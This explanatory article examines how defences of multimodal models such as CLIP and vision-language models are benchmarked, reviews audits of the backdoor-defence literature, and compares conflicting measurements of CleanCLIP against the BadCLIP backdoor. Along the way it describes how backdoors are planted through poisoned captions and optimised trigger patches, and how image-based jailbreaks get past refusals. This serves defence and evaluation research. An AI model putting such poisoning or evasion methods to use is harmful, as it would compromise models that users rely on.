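# Backward-compatible benchmarks for testing defences of multimodal models

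## What a robustness claim about a multimodal model says

A backward-compatible benchmark is a shared test on which researchers can run a new defence against past attacks and compare its scores with those of earlier defences. Researchers who study multimodal models, which take in or relate more than one kind of data, such as images and text, have begun to ask for such benchmarks because published results are hard to compare. A paper that proposes a defence usually reports that attacks succeed less often with the defence in place. For example, attacks that worked nine times in ten might now work one time in twenty. That figure depends not only on the defence but also on which attack the researchers ran, on which model, with which data, and on who or what decided that an attack had worked.

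### Two kinds of model

Much of the research concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. A training batch of N pairs has N² possible pairings. Training makes the two embeddings more similar in the N true pairs and less similar in the N² − N false ones, so matching images and captions end up close together in a shared space.

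To classify a photograph with CLIP, which doesn't generate text, a user turns each candidate label into a caption ("a photo of a tench"), embeds the captions and the photograph, and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples for the task.

A vision-language model (VLM), as the term is used here, writes text in response to an image and a prompt. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the usual design into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The encoder commonly cuts the image into small squares and computes a vector for each. A connector, often just a matrix or a small network, converts those vectors into the format of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the image vectors and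 the prompt together and generates its answer one token at a time.

The two kinds of model often share an image encoder. LLaVA, the VLM introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a single trainable matrix to connect CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna. Later families such as InternVL and Qwen-VL adopted the same layout of encoder, connector and language model, according to *From Pixels to Words* (2026). A flaw in an image encoder, or a repair to it, can therefore carry over to a chatbot built on it. However, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists several models, among them Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, that feed image patches into the language model without a visual encoder. A defence that retrains the visual encoder cannot be applied to these models, so a benchmark cannot assume that every defence will run on every model.

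### Three families of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at test time, without changing the model, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can make CLIP label a photograph of a cat as a teapot by shifting each colour value by at most one step out of 255. The shifts have to be well chosen, but they are too small for a person to notice.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually through its training data, and that a trigger later switches on. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) built a harmless example in *CleanCLIP*. They added a trigger, such as a small patch, to 1,500 of the 3 million images in a training set and replaced the captions of those images with captions about bananas. This is a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that the attacker has altered) of 0.05 per cent. The CLIP model they trained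 on this data classified ordinary pictures much as a clean model would, but classified almost any picture with the trigger as a banana.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Suppose a developer trains a school's homework assistant to refuse to write essays. The assistant refuses when a pupil types the essay question, but writes the essay when the pupil photographs the question on a worksheet and asks it to complete the page. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which aim to break a model's safety training and draw out content it should withhold, from classical adversarial attacks, which aim to degrade the model's accuracy at a task.

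Some attacks belong to more than one family. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on VLMs, includes a backdoor whose trigger switches off the model's refusals, so it is also a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks on VLMs optimise tiny changes to an image, using the same mathematics as adversarial examples. A paper that claims protection "against jailbreaks" may therefore cover one of these routes but not another.

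Defences can act at several points:

- on the training data, by filtering out suspicious examples before anyone trains on them;
- during training, by changing what the model learns from. One line of work on CLIP, which *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) traces back to a method called TeCoA, updates the model on adversarial examples;
- on the finished model. Bansal and colleagues took their poisoned CLIP and trained it further on 100,000 clean pairs, with an added objective that makes each encoder learn from its own kind of data independently of the other;
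- on the input, by cleaning up an image or blocking a suspicious request;
- on the output, where a separate guard model checks the answer and blocks or rewrites it.

Jia and colleagues add a group of defences that intervene while the model is generating, for instance by adjusting the probabilities of the next word. What a test has to supply depends on the stage at which the defence acts. Testing an input filter for adversarial images requires only a set of altered images and the model they target. Testing a data filter requires the poisoned training set, and then training a model on whatever the filter lets through.

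### Two numbers and five terms

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts judged successful, so defenders want it to be low. It is simple to compute for a backdoor in CLIP. Bansal and colleagues took non-banana test images that carried the trigger and computed the fraction that the model labelled "banana". They excluded images of real bananas because that label would have been correct.

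ASR means little without clean accuracy, the model's performance on inputs that contain no attack. A chatbot that refuses every request has a jailbreak ASR of zero but is useless. In one of the CleanCLIP experiments, the poisoned model had an ASR of 99.94 per cent and a clean accuracy of 19.06 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A useful defence has to lower the ASR without greatly reducing clean accuracy.

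Zero is also not always the right baseline for ASR. In the *BackdoorVLM* experiments, a LLaVA model with no backdoor had an ASR of 35.6 per cent on the jailbreak test with no trigger present. A defence could therefore remove a jailbreak backdoor completely and still leave an ASR of about a third.

Every reported ASR is thus a function of at least five things:

ASR(defence, attack, model, data, judge)

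The attack term includes the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. The data term covers both the training examples that the attacker altered and the test inputs. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. For CLIP, this is a rule that compares two labels, while for a VLM that writes paragraphs, it is often another language model.

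Suppose one paper tests defence A and reports an attack success rate of 8 per cent, and another tests defence B and reports 15 per cent. The papers use different attacks, models, data and judges. Both figures are invented.

| | Paper 1's conditions | Paper 2's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 95% |
| Defence A | 8% | never run |
| Defence B | never run | 15% |

Defence A has the lower rate, and defence B has the larger drop from the undefended rate. Neither fact shows which is better, because nobody tested A under Paper 2's conditions or B under Paper 1's. With the same published figures, B would be better under both sets of conditions if A scored 60 per cent and B 3 per cent in those missing tests, but A would be better under both if A scored 5 per cent and B 12 per cent.

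The reason shows up if one splits the gap between the two published numbers. Write c1 and c2 for the conditions of the two papers:

ASR(A, c1) − ASR(B, c2) = [ASR(A, c1) − ASR(B, c1)] + [ASR(B, c1) − ASR(B, c2)]

The left side is 8 − 15 = −7 points. On the right, the first bracket is the difference between the defences and the second is the difference between the conditions. If B is at 3 per cent in Paper 1's conditions, the brackets are +5 and −12. If B is at 12 per cent, they are −4 and −3. Both pairs add up to −7, so a reader with only the two papers cannot tell which pair is correct.

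*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this problem. It examines a study of text jailbreaks that reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one, on the same language model and with the same judge. The new method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the established one had a single response. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 per cent. So a large part of the gap could come from the number of tries, a setting hidden in the attack term. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two ASRs support a comparison when they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each is a valid measure of its own quantity.

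Papers on multimodal defences can differ in ways that look trivial, such as the label a backdoor produces. Bansal and colleagues used "banana", while *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), which also proposes a defence for CLIP, uses "umbrella". The choice may hardly matter, but confirming that requires testing both labels.

Two experiments can be comparable without being identical. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), which deals with AI agents, states that they may differ only in factors that the declared purpose of the comparison allows to vary. An experiment meant to rank defences should vary the defence and either keep the other four terms fixed or vary them in the same way for every defence.

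### Three demands in one word

A benchmark is like a table with a row for each defence, a column for each attack and an attack success rate (ASR) in each cell. "Backward-compatible" covers three separate requirements.

1. **A new defence can face old attacks.** Whoever adds a row can fill it in under the existing columns. This needs the old attacks in working order.
2. **An old defence can be rerun against new attacks.** Whoever adds a column can fill it in for the existing rows. This needs the old defences in working order, with their code and settings.
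3. **Scores keep their meaning across versions.** A 12 per cent from two years ago and a 12 per cent from today stand for the same thing, or the maintainers have published how the two relate.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, supports both demands. On the first, it notes that many defences were broken by existing, unmodified attacks, which their designers could have discovered before publishing. On the second, it advises researchers to report how earlier defences perform under the strongest attacks on them, because the originally published figures are sometimes wrong and new defences have been built on old ones that were already broken.

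An example from outside security shows why the third demand is separate from the others. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected faulty tasks and grading rules in WorkBench, which tests AI agents on office tasks, then scored the same model, GPT-4, on both versions. GPT-4 scored 49 per cent on the old version and 57 per cent on the new one, though the model had not improved. A reader comparing a 2024 score with a 2026 score would have mistaken the eight-point effect of the corrections for progress in AI. Correcting the judge in a security benchmark could likewise raise a new defence's score without the defence being any better.

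A benchmark can meet one requirement without meeting the others. For example, a public folder of altered images lets researchers test new defences against old attacks, at least on the models those images target, but it doesn't help anyone rerun an old defence whose code is no longer available.

"Backward-compatible" has an older and better-known use in machine learning, where it describes a model rather than, as here, a test. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) aims to upgrade the model behind an image search system without reprocessing millions of stored images, which saves computation. The new model counts as backward-compatible if comparing its embeddings of new queries with the old model's stored embeddings gives better search results than the old model did by itself. *VIBRA* (Yang, Liu and Zhao, 2026) does the same for CLIP-type models.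 Since both literatures use CLIP, a search for the phrase returns papers from both.

### Where the call for such benchmarks comes from

Peellawalage, Dibbo and Vhaduri (2026) apply the phrase to multimodal security in *Meta-Research on Backdoors*, a preprint from April 2026. Having surveyed 16 papers, most of which used their own datasets, and looked at conflicting results for an attack called BadCLIP, they write that "without backward-compatible benchmarks, claims of robustness are difficult to substantiate." They set out five requirements for a benchmark:

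1. The data should persist: public datasets with fixed splits, documented preprocessing and version control.
2. Studies should state their threat model, including the attacker's access to model and data, the poisoning budget, the trigger and the stage of the attack.
3. New defences should face established classes of attack. The preprint names pixel-level, semantic, instruction-based and test-time backdoors.
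4. Tests should cover pretraining, instruction tuning (later training in which a model learns to follow instructions) and use of the finished model, or researchers should justify a narrower choice.
5. Metrics should be shared, and should go beyond ASR to the loss of clean performance, consistency between modalities, the quality of generated text and computing cost, preferably averaged over several random seeds.

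Only the third of these is called "backward-compatible evaluation" in the preprint, and it matches the requirement to test new defences against old attacks. Fixed data and shared metrics help keep scores comparable over time. The list does not require rerunning old defences against new attacks or keeping the poisoned models themselves. Keeping the models matters because a backdoor is in a model's weights, and a second team that trains on the same poisoned data will not get exactly the same model. The five requirements are a reasonable start, but they are looser than the definition above.

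Peellawalage and colleagues write about backdoors, but the same problem affects the other two families of attack. Jia and colleagues complain that results on multimodal jailbreaks are hard to compare because researchers measure their attacks against different rival attacks and test them on different defences. With adversarial examples, the difficulty is often that papers differ in how much they let the attacker change the input. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tests two settings from earlier work on CLIP. One lets the attack change each pixel value by up to 1/255 and gives it 2 optimisation steps, while the other allows 2/255 and 10 steps. A paper that reports only the first setting has tested its defence against a weaker attack, and readers can't tell this from the ASR alone.

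## What audits of the defence literature found

Counting what researchers did in their papers is one way to test the complaint that published results are hard to compare. Two groups have done this for backdoors. One read a small set of papers on multimodal models, and the other read a much larger set, mostly about image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture.

### Sixteen papers on multimodal backdoors

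*Meta-Research on Backdoors*, the April 2026 preprint that calls for backward-compatible benchmarks, covers 16 papers. Of these, 14 used custom datasets that did not overlap, and 2 reused data from an earlier study unchanged. A quarter of the papers justified their threat model, and fewer than a fifth (three at most) tested robustness outside their main setting.

The preprint is weak evidence of how large the problem is. It has not been peer reviewed, and it doesn't name the 16 papers or explain how they were found, selected and classified. They are probably the 16 consecutive references discussed in its review sections. Eleven of those present attacks (two of them on text-only models), four present defences and one is the benchmark BackdoorVLM. If so, the percentages mostly describe how researchers test attacks.

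The word "custom" is also broad, since it includes subsets of public collections such as LAION and COCO. It seems to cover these subsets whether or not the team published the list of images it sampled, although others can reuse a subset only if the list is public.

The sample is also small. Even if the 16 papers were a random draw from a large literature, 4 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share of about 10 to 50 per cent. The dataset figure of 14 out of 16 is more precise, with a range of roughly 64 to 97 per cent. It seems safe to conclude that reusing data unchanged is uncommon in this field, but not to quote 87.5 per cent as a measurement.

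### 183 papers on backdoor defences

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale and with a clearer method. They collected the 181 backdoor defence papers that nine leading AI and security conferences published between 2018 and 2025, and added two more that later papers often use for comparison. They read every paper and recorded its data, models, attacks, metrics and assumptions in a spreadsheet for others to use.

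About 73 per cent of the defences were evaluated on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Only about 20 per cent of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. The audit's conclusion gives the first figure as the share that used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that most papers used three datasets, so the version without "only" is safer.

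Most papers tested one to five attacks. The two most popular, BadNets (a small patch as the trigger) and Blended (a faint overlay), date from 2017. Abad and colleagues date SIG, the newest of the five most used attacks, to 2021, but that date is doubtful because the 2021 paper they cite for it is instead about the traces that backdoors leave in a network's weights. The defences that papers chose for comparison were old too. ABL, the newest of the most common ones, is also from 2021.

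About 58 per cent of the papers considered an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The share was about 55 per cent at AI conferences and 67 per cent at security conferences. These figures contradict the audit's introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test defences this way. However, the audit recorded only whether a paper considered such an attack, not how hard the attacker tried, so the share of papers with a demanding test is probably lower.

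About 80 per cent of the papers released their code, but their reporting was less complete. Only about 48 per cent of papers at AI conferences and 39 per cent at security conferences gave clean accuracy, without which a low ASR means little. Some of these omissions are harmless, because a method that only detects whether a model contains a backdoor doesn't change the model's answers, so its false alarms matter more than clean accuracy. Many papers also left out the ASR without any defence, which is harder to excuse because readers then can't tell how much the defence achieved. Around 5 per cent reported how long the defence took to run.

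### What happened when the auditors ran the defences

Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences themselves (15 in some parts of their text), choosing only those with working public code. They used five attacks, four image classifiers and three datasets: MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. For most attacks they poisoned 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the training data, and they also ran the defences with no attack. In total, 2,798 runs succeeded, taking more than 170 days of computing time.

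Several defences that worked on small images failed on large ones. The table shows results for six of them with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. Each figure is an average over attacks and classifiers.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | did not finish | did not finish |
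| Trap and Replace | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |

NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced clean accuracy to 0.1 per cent, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes. I-BAU had a very low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K only because it made the models unusable. BadExpert preserved accuracy on both datasets but left most of the backdoor working.

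Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced clean accuracy to about 12 per cent. A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-100 would have rejected it.

Some of these failures may come from poor settings. Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defence's official code and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several of the defences. The averages for the two datasets also cover slightly different sets of attacks. Two of the five attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on ImageNet-1K even with no defence, so they can't show whether a defence works there. The other three succeeded between 48 and 91 per cent of the time without a defence, and Metasift cut each of them to below 1 per cent.

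The team also repeated one experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy barely changed between runs for most defences, but the ASR varied a lot for more than half of them. Some papers report the ASR from only one run, which could therefore be far from the average.

These findings apply only indirectly to multimodal models. A few of the 183 papers deal with CLIP, but the experiments used ordinary image classifiers with fixed lists of labels, without captions, prompts or generated text. The results for different architectures are perhaps the most relevant, because many CLIP models use a vision transformer as their image encoder, whereas researchers developed most backdoor defences on convolutional networks, an older design. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the attack success rate to about 7 per cent on one convolutional network but only to about 51 per cent on a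 vision transformer. A defence that works well on image classifiers might likewise be less effective on CLIP.

### Jailbreaks and adversarial examples

Nobody seems to have audited multimodal defences against jailbreaks or adversarial examples on a similar scale, though there are narrower checks. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists only one work that had compared jailbreak attacks and defences on VLMs under common conditions, MMJ-Bench, which covered six attacks and four defences. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) audits the use of keyword matching to score defences on two families of VLM. For some of the safety results it had only totals, because the models' answers were no longer available, so nobody could rescore them with a better method.

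Evaluations of defences for text-only models have similar problems. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, say that earlier comparisons of jailbreak defences used inconsistent definitions of attack success rate and different experimental settings. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds that researchers have no common standard for how long a response the model should produce before a judge scores it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which covers security research involving language models more widely, checked 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers openly discussed only 15.7 per cent of the pitfalls they contained.

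For adversarial examples, the most useful evidence comes from *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026), which also promotes a defence of its own. The paper describes the threat model behind six earlier defences that protect CLIP at test time. In the reported results for all six, the attacker knows everything about CLIP but nothing about the defence. Malik and colleagues use the same threat model so that their scores are comparable. This helps with ranking the defences, but none of these results show how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

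Testing a defence outside the main setting can also change how effective it appears. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with versions trained to resist adversarial examples, testing them on natural variation in images instead of optimised pixel changes. The robust versions did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### Missing pairs of attacks and defences

These gaps matter because a reader has to make assumptions to fill them. If a benchmark is a table of defences against attacks, most papers fill in only a few cells of one row. Suppose there are eight known attacks and a paper reports an ASR of 5 per cent against each of four. The defence's average ASR over all eight could be anywhere from 2.5 per cent, if the other four attacks never succeed, to 52.5 per cent, if they always do. The worst case, which matters most when attackers can choose their method, could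 be anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent.

Abad and colleagues warn that a defence which stops a difficult attack does not always stop an easy one, so the empty cells cannot be filled by assuming that it will. BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, still had an attack success rate of 93.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 against one of their defences, which is based on clustering the training data.

Luo and Han give an example from text jailbreaks, where the model's safety training serves as the defence. With 15 tries per request, one attack succeeded on 2 per cent of requests to Llama 2 and on all requests to Llama 3. Another attack, DSN, succeeded on 97 per cent of requests to Llama 2 and 30 per cent of requests to Llama 3. Someone who had seen only the Llama 2 results would have picked the wrong attack as the main threat to Llama 3.

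The empty cells are also unlikely to be random, since the people proposing a defence choose which attacks to run. A team might skip an attack because its code is broken, it takes too long, or the defence does badly against it, and readers usually can't tell which.

Computing time explains many of the gaps. The runs by Abad and colleagues averaged about an hour and a half each. Testing all 183 defences against the same five attacks, on the same four models and three datasets, at four poisoning rates, would take 43,920 runs, or over seven years of computing time at that rate. This rough estimate leaves out runs that time out.

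Even studies designed for comparison test only some combinations of model, attack and defence. Jia and colleagues tested 16 multimodal models against eight jailbreaks, but their analysis of 13 defences covers four attacks and three models, or 156 of a possible 1,664 combinations. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, then chose five attacks for the main defence tests, largely because these did well against undefended models. This is a sensible way to limit the number of tests, but an attack that is mediocre against an undefended model might still get past a defence that stops the others.

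### When rivals rerun a defence

A team with a new defence needs scores for older defences under the same conditions, so it usually runs the older ones itself. This supplies the missing scores, but the team knows its own method best and has a reason to want it to score higher. It may also use a different version of an older defence from the one originally tested.

Two 2026 papers on CLIP show how much such scores can vary. Both report ImageNet results for TeCoA, which retrains CLIP on adversarial examples, and for TTC, which leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a counteracting change to each incoming image. The last two columns give accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the model still labels correctly.

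| Paper | Ordinary CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, under attack | TTC, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* | 69.9% | 69.2% | 67.5% | 35.8% |
| *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* | 59.69% | 34.89% | 18.89% | 38.41% |

TeCoA beats TTC by more than 30 points in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) but loses to it by almost 20 in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026). Both tables could be correct. Ordinary CLIP's clean accuracy differs by ten points between the papers, so the two teams evidently started from different CLIP models. TeCoA's clean accuracy differs by 34 points, which suggests that "TeCoA" refers to two quite different retrained models. But a third team citing TeCoA's score could choose either figure, and the choice would determine whether its own defence looked impressive.

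Reruns can also expose mistakes. Malik and colleagues rescored a defence called Defend-CLIP at its published settings and found that the usual method had inflated its accuracy under attack by up to 4.5 points. Earlier researchers had attacked every test image, including those that CLIP already misclassified. The attack pushes an image away from its true label, and a defence of this type pushes it back, sometimes far enough that CLIP labels it correctly for the first time. The usual method counts this as a successful defence, even though CLIP had misclassified the image before the attack.

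The same paper's rerun of another rival, AOM, is less reassuring. Malik and colleagues got AOM's scores by running the Defend-CLIP code with the step that decides whether to intervene switched off. This may reproduce AOM faithfully, since the two methods share their main operation, but confirming this would require running AOM's original code under the same conditions.

Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report. Teams would not need to rerun old defences if they used the same conditions as the list. The paper also recommends that teams put as much effort into tuning other defences as into tuning their own.

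### Choosing settings after seeing the results

Most defences have adjustable settings, such as a threshold for treating an input as suspicious. If researchers try several values on the test data and report the best one, the score will partly reflect luck. Suppose ten settings each have a true ASR of 20 per cent, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 12 per cent on average. An equally good rival that the team ran once, at its default setting, would average 20 per cent.

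Malik and colleagues publish enough detail to show how much a setting can matter. One setting in their defence, ReACT-CLIP, controls how far it pushes the embedding of a suspicious image. ReACT-CLIP uses 2.0, while AOM and Defend-CLIP use their published value of 1.2. Malik and colleagues justify 2.0 with a sweep over the same 12 datasets they use for their main results.

At 2.0, ReACT-CLIP's accuracy under the weakest attack is 58.47 per cent, ahead of AOM at 55.86 per cent. At 1.2 it would have scored 50.3 per cent, below AOM. Against the strongest attack in the main comparison, it leads at either value, but its lead over the best rival would shrink from 46.5 points to about 27 at 1.2. Malik and colleagues argue that their method can use the higher value safely because it adjusts the correction to each image. That may be right, but the claim about weak attacks depends on using that value.

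Researchers have just as much freedom in choosing the attack settings. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues, Metasift had an average ASR of 8.3 per cent when 0.5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, against 26.7 per cent for Trap and Replace. When 20 per cent of the data was poisoned, the figures were 68.3 per cent for Metasift and 17.5 per cent for Trap and Replace. A paper that reported only one of these rates could truthfully rank either defence ahead on ASR, depending on which rate it used.

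## How the measured effect of CleanCLIP on BadCLIP varies between papers

CleanCLIP retrains a poisoned CLIP model to remove its backdoor, and BadCLIP is an attack designed to survive that kind of cleaning. Three papers have measured how often BadCLIP still works on ImageNet after CleanCLIP. Their figures run from 19.6 to 89.7 per cent, and both extremes come from CLIP models with the same type of image encoder. The experimental details in the papers can explain part of the gap.

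### How CleanCLIP retrains a poisoned model

Training on poisoned data links the trigger to captions about a particular subject, such as bananas. Bansal and colleagues try to break this link by retraining the model on clean image-caption pairs with two objectives at once.

The first is CLIP's original training objective, the contrastive loss, which keeps the model useful. The second works within each kind of data. CleanCLIP makes a distorted copy of every image in a batch and a reworded copy of every caption. For image i, the loss is

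−log [ exp(s(i, i′)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k′)/τ) ]

where s(i, k′) is the similarity between the embedding of image i and that of the distorted copy of image k, and τ is a scaling factor learned in training. The loss is small when an image lies closer to its own copy than to the copies of other images. Captions get the same treatment, and by default the two objectives have equal weight.

The image half of this second objective doesn't use captions, so the image encoder has to embed images according to what they look like. Bansal and colleagues checked the effect by measuring the squared distance between the embeddings of an image with and without a trigger, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite). The trigger was a faint overlay of random noise. The average distance was 1.62 in a poisoned model and 0.57 after CleanCLIP, compared with 0.4 in an unpoisoned model.

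### Why BadCLIP resists cleaning

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who controls the training of a CLIP model and publishes the poisoned model for others to download. The trigger is a square patch that covers about 0.5 per cent of the image.

BadCLIP uses a trigger patch optimised for CLIP so that, even before poisoning, it moves an image's embedding towards the text for "banana" and towards photographs of real bananas. Older attacks use an arbitrary pattern, so the poisoned training has to create the whole link to the target label. Because BadCLIP's patch is already close to the text, a small change to the model's weights is enough to plant the backdoor, which makes it harder to detect. Its closeness to real photographs helps the backdoor survive cleaning, because retraining the model on ordinary pictures of bananas does little to undo what it has learned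 about the trigger.

In the original experiments, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR of BadNets to 17.1 per cent and that of Blended to 18.4 per cent, but BadCLIP's ASR was still 89.6 per cent. Liang and colleagues also tested BadCLIP's two design ideas separately and together. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 74.5 per cent with only the text part, 65.2 per cent with only the image part, and 87.6 per cent with both. Choosing more carefully which images to poison raised it to 89.6 per cent.

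Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) use the name *BadCLIP* for a different attack, which leaves CLIP's weights untouched and puts the backdoor in an add-on. Many users adapt CLIP to a task by prompt learning, which replaces the fixed words of a caption such as "a photo of a ..." with vectors learned from a few labelled images. Bai and colleagues assume that a malicious supplier provides this service. The supplier's add-on generates the vectors from each input image, so a trigger in the image changes both the image embedding and the text embeddings. With 16 training images per class, the attack had an average ASR of over 99 per cent across 11 datasets. CleanCLIP retrains CLIP's two encoders, which this attack leaves clean.

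Both BadCLIP papers appeared at CVPR 2024, and Bai and colleagues mention the other attack as parallel work. Another attack, BadCLIP++, followed in February 2026. A benchmark with a column labelled "BadCLIP" therefore has to specify which attack was used. From here on, "BadCLIP" refers to the attack by Liang and colleagues.

### Four measurements of the same pairing

Two later papers tested CleanCLIP against BadCLIP as a baseline for their own defences. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes RVPT. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) proposes PAR and reports results for both a convolutional encoder, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. All the experiments start from OpenAI's public CLIP models, use "banana" as the target label and draw their training pairs from CC3M, a dataset of about 3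 million captioned images.

| | Liang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Singh and colleagues, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASR after CleanCLIP** | 89.6% | 89.7% | 40.1% | 19.6% |
| ASR with no defence | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Clean accuracy before CleanCLIP | 58.6% | 61.3% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Clean accuracy after CleanCLIP | 54.0% | 57.6% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
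| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| Source of poisoned model | the attack's inventors | attack re-implemented | downloaded from the inventors | attack rebuilt with the inventors' code |
| Pairs used for poisoning | 500,000 | 500,000 | as in the original | 400,000 |
| Poisoning rate | 0.3% | 0.3% | as in the original | 0.5% |
| Clean pairs used by CleanCLIP | 100,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |

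The two ResNet-50 results are the easiest to compare. Singh and colleagues downloaded the poisoned model that Liang and colleagues released, and their figures for it before cleaning match the original ones, so the test images or prompts are unlikely to have caused the disagreement. Clean accuracy after CleanCLIP is also almost the same, but the remaining ASR differs by 49.5 points. The cause is very probably how each team ran CleanCLIP.

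Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to better training settings. However, they also gave CleanCLIP two and a half times as many clean pairs, and neither paper changes the settings or the number of pairs while keeping the other fixed. Two more runs on the same poisoned model would separate the two effects, one with the new settings and 100,000 pairs and the other with the old settings and 250,000.

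Other experiments suggest that the settings matter more. Singh and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) for CleanCLIP on a model with a different trigger, a striped patch. Raising the rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 cut the ASR from 89.1 to 16.8 per cent, but also cut clean accuracy from 55.5 to 49.8 per cent. The amount of data had a smaller effect in their tests of PAR, where increasing the number of clean pairs from 100,000 to 250,000 reduced the ASR for the same trigger from 56.0 to 42.4 per cent. Neither experiment involved BadCLIP, so this is only weak evidence. The source of the clean pairs seems to matter little, since Liang and colleagues still measured an ASR of 87.2 per cent after replacing CC3M with another collection of captioned images.

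The lower of the two ResNet-50 figures is stronger evidence of what CleanCLIP can do. Liang and colleagues were promoting an attack, and Singh and colleagues a rival defence, so both teams gained from a high ASR after CleanCLIP. The lower figure also came with no greater loss of clean accuracy. The higher figure may still be what a user would get with less suitable settings.

The gap between the two ViT-B/32 results is larger, at 70 points, and harder to explain. Here both teams used 250,000 clean pairs from CC3M, which rules out the quantity of clean data. But they built their poisoned models separately, and several things changed together:

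- **How they cleaned.** Singh and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high, with larger batches and half as many passes through the data. That works out at roughly 4,900 large updates, against 39,000 small ones for Zhang and colleagues, who write that they chose their settings to preserve clean accuracy and not only to lower the ASR.
- **How they poisoned.** Singh and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high when planting the backdoor. Liang and colleagues argue that a backdoor is easier to remove if planting it changed the weights a lot, so this could have made their model easier to clean.
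- **How strong the backdoor was.** It worked on 95.0 per cent of images before cleaning in one paper and 99.8 per cent in the other.

The poisoning rate probably doesn't explain the gap. It was higher in the experiment where less of the backdoor survived, and more poisoned examples should, if anything, make a backdoor stronger. Random variation is also too small to explain it. When Singh and colleagues repeated PAR three times on the ResNet-50 model, the standard deviation of the ASR was 3.1 points.

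The two results by Singh and colleagues, for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, also don't isolate the effect of the encoder, because only the ResNet-50 model came from the attack's inventors. The close agreement between 89.6 and 89.7 per cent doesn't establish a successful replication, because the encoder and the number of clean pairs both changed, and their effects could have cancelled out.

### RVPT and the choice of baseline

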